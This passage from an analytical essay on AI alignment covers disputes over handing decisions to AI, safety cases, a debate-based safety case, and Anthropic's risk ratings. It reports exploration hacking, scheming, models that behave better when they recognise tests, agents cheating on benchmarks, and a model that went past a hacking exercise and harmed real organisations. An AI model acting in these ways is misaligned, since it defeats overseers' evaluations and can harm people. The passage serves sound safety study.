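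The title is therefore a stronger claim than the one the paper argues for. "Alignment" means agreement with human values in the first step, a guarantee under all conditions in the second, and a property of a single system in the third. If each meaning has its own name, as Chalmers suggests, a defender of alignment research can accept much of what Großmann says. The two could still disagree about how much of the danger comes from AIs interacting with each other and with institutions, which was also Alfour's worry in his discussion with Christiano. They could also disagree about whether waiting for a technical solution delays other protections.

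### A public quarrel over handing decisions to AI

In late November 2026, the heads of several AI companies argued in public about the target of giving superintelligent AI some of humanity's decision-making power. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that support for this target was common inside Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future.

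Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called letting AI govern "a terrible idea" but had a mixed view of letting AI complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He would also consider limits on AI that builds the next AI with little supervision, and on uses that destroy jobs faster than people can adapt.

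This narrowed the dispute. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) points out that Altman had also called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and suggests that the leaders may be closer in practice than they sound. Amodei, Altman and Wang now all say they reject a handover. In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Mills (2026) quotes Amodei's complaint that his rivals repeat phrases about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". If he is right, their agreement could be only verbal, like the dispute before it.

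The distinction between governing and completing a task is clear for a car but much less so for other things Amodei has discussed. In a 2024 essay he described a possible future economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, which looks a lot like governing. In February 2026 he said that people would want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. A hospital's decision about which patient gets a liver, for example, is both a task and an exercise of power. He has also said that people will want to stay in charge of many things even if they decide worse than AI would. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that his reply did not address his earlier remarks.

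Giving AI many separate tasks can also add up to giving it power. Castro cites the historian Yuval Noah Harari's fear that people will stop understanding finance, politics and science, which could happen without anyone voting to let AI govern. Carlsmith's definition would not count this as a loss of control as long as people gave the power away freely and no AI sought it against their intentions. The dispute is largely about what people should do after they have solved alignment in Carlsmith's sense.

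People who agreed on the target also disagreed about a forecast. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball, who is OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks many people in the industry expect AI to push humans aside. He says they feel it is inevitable and don't necessarily think it is good. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that most of the companies do not want a handover but thinks they have no better plan. He knows of only one alternative that is not at least as bad, which is not to build superintelligence. If he is right, a company can sincerely reject a handover while working towards one.

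Some people did not believe Amodei. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, finds support for a handover in Amodei's writing and more explicit support in statements by other Anthropic leaders.

### Why targets stay vague

Stating a target ends arguments about whether a result counts. Once each side says which meaning it had in mind, they can settle whether a well-guarded but hostile AI is "aligned", or whether a ban on superintelligence is a failure. People can then see more clearly that they disagree about how fast AI will improve, whether anyone can control it, and what people owe to each other and perhaps to AIs. Clearer definitions do not resolve those questions. Carlsmith's readers found several of them only because he had been so explicit.

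Some researchers, such as those who study agent foundations for deconfusion (the first of Rice's three cases), can't yet honestly state a target. Others could state one, but would then have to defend the forecasts behind it. Much of Carlsmith's essay explains why he left out standards that other people consider essential.

The word "alignment" also benefits whoever can claim it. Ngo noted that workshops, career advice and grants go to "alignment researchers", so somebody would lose money or standing under any narrower definition. Companies have a similar reason to keep "human control" vague, since customers and voters like the phrase and a precise definition might rule out a product. Amodei could give critics like Williams something to check by listing decisions that Anthropic would never let an AI make, even if the AI made them better than people do.

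## Whether safety cases resolve disagreement

A developer that can't say what would solve alignment in general can still argue that one AI system is safe enough for one use. A structured argument of this kind, backed by evidence, is called a safety case. It starts from a top claim, such as "this chatbot will not help anyone make a biological weapon while it is on sale to the public". The developer splits this into smaller claims, perhaps that few dangerous questions get past a filter and that the answers to those few would not help much. It keeps splitting until each claim rests on something people can inspect, such as a test result or a proof. A good case also explains why the smaller claims are enough to establish the larger one, and lists defeaters, which are possible facts that would undermine the evidence.

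A critic of a safety case has to reject a particular claim, a piece of evidence or the inference from the evidence to the claim, not just call the system unsafe. The critic and the developer should therefore at least find out where they disagree.

### From reactors to language models

Safety cases came into formal use in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). They suit regulators who set goals and leave each company to show how it meets them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists aviation and autonomous vehicles among the other industries that use safety cases, but finds little clarity about what they would look like for advanced AI.

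*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) gave an early answer by describing four kinds of argument a developer could make for an AI's safety. The developer could argue that the AI is unable to cause a catastrophe, that the measures around it are strong enough to prevent one, or that it is trustworthy even though it could cause one. For much more powerful systems, people might have to rely on credible AI advisers. Google DeepMind has since committed to producing safety cases for future systems that cross certain capability thresholds, and Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to similar documents.

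Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety engineering, think AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" without much of the method. Aircraft engineers build their case from the first design until the aircraft goes out of service. An engine is safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, and a test flight without a crash is only part of the evidence. AI developers have mostly argued at the time of release that they looked for problems and found none.

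Ryan Greenblatt had a different complaint, that writing a safety case harms researchers' thinking because it makes them argue that a model is safe. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way to collect evidence about risks during development. The dispute is partly about what the term means, since Greenblatt was attacking a document that justifies a decision, while Feakins and colleagues were defending a process that should start long before the decision. Clearer terminology would not answer another sceptic's objection that an AI, unlike a reactor or a plane, might try to defeat the argument for its safety.

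### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to argue that a dangerous AI is trustworthy. It describes a hypothetical AI that is slightly better than people at AI research and works inside the company that made it. One copy answers researchers' questions but can't run code. Another works in a data centre with no outside connection. This copy receives a question, spends perhaps 12 hours on work that would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. They also keep both copies away from questions that involve value judgements.

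The main fear is that the AI will sabotage the research, for example by faking results. The developers train the AI through debate and continue this training while it works. The case has four main claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the AI to play the debate game about as well as possible. | A proof that AIs with realistic computing power can play this well; signs that further training no longer helps; a guarantee that the AI is not avoiding winning strategies | Nobody knows how to get the guarantee. |
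| An AI that plays this well makes mistakes in only a small share of cases. | A proof that one debate gives nearly the same answer as examining every argument; trials of human judges | Judges may share a bias, and small errors might change the answer. |
| The share of mistakes stays small while the AI is in use. | Evidence that developers retrain it often enough on its actual work | Retraining comes too late if a single mistake can be disastrous. |
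| So few mistakes can't cause an unacceptable outcome. | Expert analysis of how the AI could do harm; a calculation of how many bad actions it can take | The AI might find a way to do harm with fewer actions. |

The guarantee in the first row concerns exploration hacking, in which an AI avoids trying a strategy because it doesn't want training to reinforce it. For example, a debater might know an excellent objection and never use it. Buhl and colleagues suggest several ways to look for this. Researchers could keep one debater fixed, train its opponent further, and see whether the fixed debater starts to lose. They could also examine the network's internal structure for training examples that would change its rewards unusually fast. With the problem stated this way, nobody has to define "scheming", the secret pursuit of a hidden goal, because developers only have to show that the AI isn't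 giving up a lot of reward.

Buhl and colleagues left two evidence boxes in their diagram blank. One was for their belief, which they called mostly a hunch, that exploration hacking is the main thing that could stop training from finding the best way to play. The other was for stability, the assumption that small errors don't change a debate's result.

The last claim rests on a calculation. If the AI takes 10,000 actions in each run and 0.1% of them are mistakes, it makes an average of ten mistakes per run. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst case, that every mistake does as much harm as possible. If sabotaging a paper takes 50 bad actions, ten should not be enough. But an AI that behaved perfectly in four runs and took 50 bad actions in the fifth would also have an error rate of 0.1%. The case therefore has to show that the AI can't concentrate its mistakes in one run, which is one reason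 for resetting the data centre.

Buhl and colleagues wrote that nobody could yet make a strong argument along these lines. Even a finished argument would not cover an AI that could cause a disaster with one action. They hoped that AI under careful restrictions could do useful alignment research before anyone had to rely on a more dangerous system.

### Jobs for theorists and experimenters

Supporters of debate had been using different success criteria for the theorem, the experiments and the training method, and the sketch combines all three in one argument. Theorists have to prove that honest play is possible with limited computing power and that a short debate reaches the same answer as a complete one. Experimenters have to find out how often judges make mistakes and whether training produces good play. Because theorists don't have to show that real judges are reliable, an experimenter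 who finds an unreliable judge has not refuted the theorem.

Later results fit into this structure fairly easily. A published theorem now supports the second claim for prover–estimator debate, which Buhl and colleagues already had in mind, but the theorem depends on the stability assumption that they could not support. The 2026 experiment in which a trained critic learned to make false accusations is evidence against the second claim for the particular judge it used. The diagram also includes, as a defeater, Barnes and Christiano's doubt about knowledge that comes from seeing many examples. Buhl and colleagues thought this defeater was especially plausible in AI research, where a good researcher's taste is hard to defend step by step.

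The structure would have helped the critic and the defender who argued about the perpetual motion machine. With the system and setting stated, they could have begun by discussing whether judges can follow the relevant arguments. But someone who worries mainly about AI far beyond human ability could accept all four claims and still think the case is irrelevant, because it assumes the AI is not extremely superhuman.

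### How strong the top claim has to be

Other researchers want a much stronger top claim. In 2024 David Dalrymple and co-authors, including Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio, proposed a programme called guaranteed safe AI. It has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world. A specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which other people can check, that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may give a probability instead of a certainty:

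P(the AI violates the specification, if world model W is right) ≤ δ.

Critics focus on the middle condition. Suppose the proof gives a δ of one in a million, but there is a 2% chance that W leaves out something important. The overall bound on risk is then about 2%, and a better proof can't lower it. Critics doubt that anyone can model human bodies or societies accurately enough, or define harm precisely enough to write the specification. The second doubt is a version of the dispute over whether people can specify human values.

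Supporters reply that a world model can be incomplete if it is cautious, allowing for more possibilities than really exist. They would also start with narrow systems, such as one that helps to run an electricity grid. Since 2024, AI agents have become able to write long proofs that a computer can check, which makes the verifier look much more practical. But a proof checker can't detect whether the world model is missing something.

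Buhl's group could present a safety case claiming that a restricted research assistant won't cause unacceptable outcomes, and Dalrymple's could present one claiming a proven limit on the probability of harm. The format gives a regulator no reason to demand one rather than the other. People who disagree about whether to seek a guarantee or a stopgap will therefore disagree about what the top claim should be before they look at any evidence.

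### Greenblatt's argument from time

In 2025, Greenblatt asked whether companies could meet a strict top claim. He suggested a company should be able to show that its total risk of causing an existential catastrophe, over its lifetime, is below 0.25%. He thought companies had less than a 20% chance of producing such a safety case if, within four years, they built AI that could beat top human experts at virtually all mental work.

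One reason was theft, because a company would have to protect its models against the best-funded operations of the most capable governments, which he considered very difficult in that time. The other was scheming. He thought there was about a 15% chance that all the evidence would be reassuring, and even then he would put the chance of scheming at around 3%. The company would have to cut that risk about twelvefold by other means to reach 0.25%. Safeguards designed to hold even against a hostile AI might reduce it tenfold, but he saw perhaps a 40% chance that they would be infeasible at a cost a company could bear.

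Greenblatt also expected companies to carry on without such a case. He thought that in many circumstances a relatively careful company should not stop alone, because its rivals would keep going and it would lose the chance to use its own AI to reduce the danger from theirs. He was therefore unenthusiastic about tests that could help show a model is safe but would change nobody's plans if they showed it was dangerous. A defender of safety cases saw them as a remedy for this kind of race, because companies that had to demonstrate acceptable risk would have a reason to do more safety research. That argument depends on somebody requiring the demonstration, so the two differ mainly in their political forecasts.

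Greenblatt raised another problem that applies even without a race, which is that a risk estimate depends on what the person making it believed beforehand. He therefore had to specify whose estimates he meant. He chose those of well-regarded safety researchers, naming Rohin Shah, Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving as examples.

Two assessors could agree about every piece of evidence in a safety case and still reach opposite verdicts on it. For example, a worried assessor and a sceptic might take the final medians from the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, 20% and 0.12%, as their starting estimates for a single company. Evidence that cuts the odds tenfold would bring the worried assessor down to 2.4%, still nearly ten times Greenblatt's limit. The sceptic would have been below the limit before anyone ran a test.

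### Convincing assessments with undetected errors

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (May 2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the debate sketch, describe how a safety case could persuade everybody and be wrong. They consider a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next one is not scheming. They assume that the AI doing the research is not trying to sabotage it, but think it could still help to produce a reassuring assessment of a dangerous successor.

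Their argument depends on tasks that have no clear standard of success and that people tend to misjudge, such as deciding how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about a strong one. Training rewards an AI for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain are likely to be the ones reviewers miss. An AI's mistakes may also differ from a person's. For example, a research agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. In most sciences, later experiments expose such mistakes, but in alignment, people might discover them only after releasing a dangerous AI.

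Combining the evidence is another of these tasks. Suppose someone initially thinks scheming is as likely as not, and ten papers each double the odds against it. If the papers are independent, the odds become 1,024 to 1 and the chance of scheming falls below 0.1%. If all ten rely on the same assumption about how models work, the last nine may add nothing, which would leave the odds at 2 to 1 and the chance of scheming at 33%. The overall assessment could therefore be badly wrong even if each paper is correct. Bowkis and colleagues add that debate and similar methods have no good way to combine correlated evidence like this. So even if debate could train an honest research assistant, people could not yet use it to check the whole safety case.

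Automation looks much better where researchers fix the standard of success in advance. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten faults, including deception and flattery. Existing benchmarks measured each fault, and the agents never saw the benchmark used for the final check. The best methods reduced all ten faults and also worked on larger models. For seven of the faults, the researchers also collected ideas from 28 experienced people, who had up to eight hours each but could not refine their ideas after seeing results. The agents' best method outperformed these ideas on all seven faults.

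Monitors detected cheating in 2.4% of the agents' 1,601 runs, including attempts to resubmit the same method to get a better score by chance. Chen and colleagues present their work as safer to automate than the kind Bowkis and colleagues worry about. The two papers are compatible, because even if an agent is very good at lowering a deception score, someone still has to judge what a low score implies about a much more capable AI.

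### Anthropic's "low" rating

Anthropic has published several arguments of this kind about its own models. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), Bowman, Wagner and colleagues concluded that the risk of the company's deployed models acting in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic raised its rating to "low" in August 2026, and SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) attributes the increase to recent cybersecurity incidents. The rating can therefore change in response to new evidence of risk, as it should.

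The August argument, in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), has eight main claims. Anthropic accepts that its models have some known faults, but argues that these are unlikely to cause catastrophic harm and that its safeguards would probably prevent such harm. It thinks its models are very unlikely to have a severe hidden fault that affects nearly everything they do, but claims only that the company would be "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm if one existed. It also claims that the report covers the important ways a model could do harm and that the risk from deliberately engineered faults is low.

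Much of this depends on the first claim, that the models are unlikely to be good at undermining oversight without anyone noticing. If that is true, the fact that Anthropic has found no severe hidden fault is good evidence that there is none; otherwise, it is much weaker evidence.

In November Anthropic kept the rating at "low" for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2. Tests can support that rating only if the model behaves the same way when it doesn't identify its situation as a test.

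### Models that recognise tests

Anthropic's August report had already listed as a limitation that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This does not show that the model believed it was being tested or acted differently as a result. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites evidence from Anthropic's own documents that awareness of being tested influenced the model's choices. A judge found signs of this inside the network in 43% of the transcripts from one set of tests, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour.

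A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with stronger safeguards, on a task that offered an easy way to cheat. The model took a shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. For the previous version, the same sentence lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one main task, and peralice describes it as tentative.

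Suppose a safety case starts from a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency, and relies on tests that would reveal it nine times in ten. If the tests find nothing, the chance falls to about 1%. But if the model recognises the tests so often that they would reveal the tendency only two times in ten, the same results lower the chance only to about 8%.

Models can also mistake real situations for tests. In July 2026 the British institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the exercise in simulation. The model often concluded, for bad reasons, that its targets were simulated.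 It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. Otherwise a developer could excuse any bad result because the model thought it was in a test, while accepting good results without checking whether the model thought the same.

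Newer models behaved better in this setting. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being tested. A safety case helps show why this matters, because only the first explanation supports a low rating. But it can't settle the question without an experiment in which the model doesn't suspect a test, and such experiments are getting harder to design.

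### Were the thresholds clear enough?

The "low" rating is public, but outsiders cannot tell from it how much more risk would make it "moderate". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with the rating but described such judgements as ultimately "a function of vibes". For biological weapons, he wanted to know what score would have made Anthropic conclude that the model had crossed the next threshold.

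A numerical threshold does not necessarily end the argument either. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a doubling of the rate of progress compared with before AI assistance. Mowshowitz reports that METR estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz objected strongly. The threshold was precise enough to show what they disagreed about, but the estimate was too rough to show who was right. METR (2026) separately assessed whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and thought it unlikely, though it was uncertain, but that is a different question from whether AI has doubled the rate of progress.

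Outside reviewers also depend on what a company shows them. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the August report. Reviewers who have only the report can check whether its conclusions follow from the evidence it describes, but not whether the description is complete. Anthropic could also have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing from it. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes expected different terms for future reviews.

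None of these decisions about Mythos 5.2 had a threshold that was public, precise and measurable enough to settle a dispute. Companies could improve on this by stating, before a test, which result would stop a release and who outside the company will check the result.

### Research that supports no current system

A safety case is about a particular system, so agent foundations has no obvious place in one. Anyone writing a safety case has to match each piece of research to a particular failure, and Dewey had already learned that the topics of highly reliable agent design don't match particular failures so simply.

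Some theoretical work does fit into safety cases. One defeater in the debate sketch is that separate runs of the AI might coordinate without communicating, because they are copies of the same system. Resetting the data centre would not prevent that. MIRI's researchers studied a similar problem in the prisoner's dilemma between copies. A theory that predicted when real AIs will reason this way would help support or defeat an actual safety case. Buhl and colleagues also hope that learning theory can show whether training will get stuck before an AI learns to play well. Combining uncertain, related pieces of evidence looks similar enough to logical uncertainty that work on one might help with the other, though nobody has shown this yet.

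The construction account of agent foundations fits safety cases less well, because its theory is for an AI that nobody has built. Its supporters could write a safety case for an imaginary system, as Buhl and colleagues did, and show which claims their theory would support. That would give Dewey much of what he asked for.

The safety case format can be unfair to deconfusion research. A funder who paid only for work that fills a box in an existing diagram would have turned down Shannon's description of ideal chess, because there was no chess program whose behaviour it could help explain. A researcher who studies how copies reason can promise to answer a known defeater, but a deconfusion researcher can't name the defeater yet, because part of the aim is to find defeaters that everyone else has missed.
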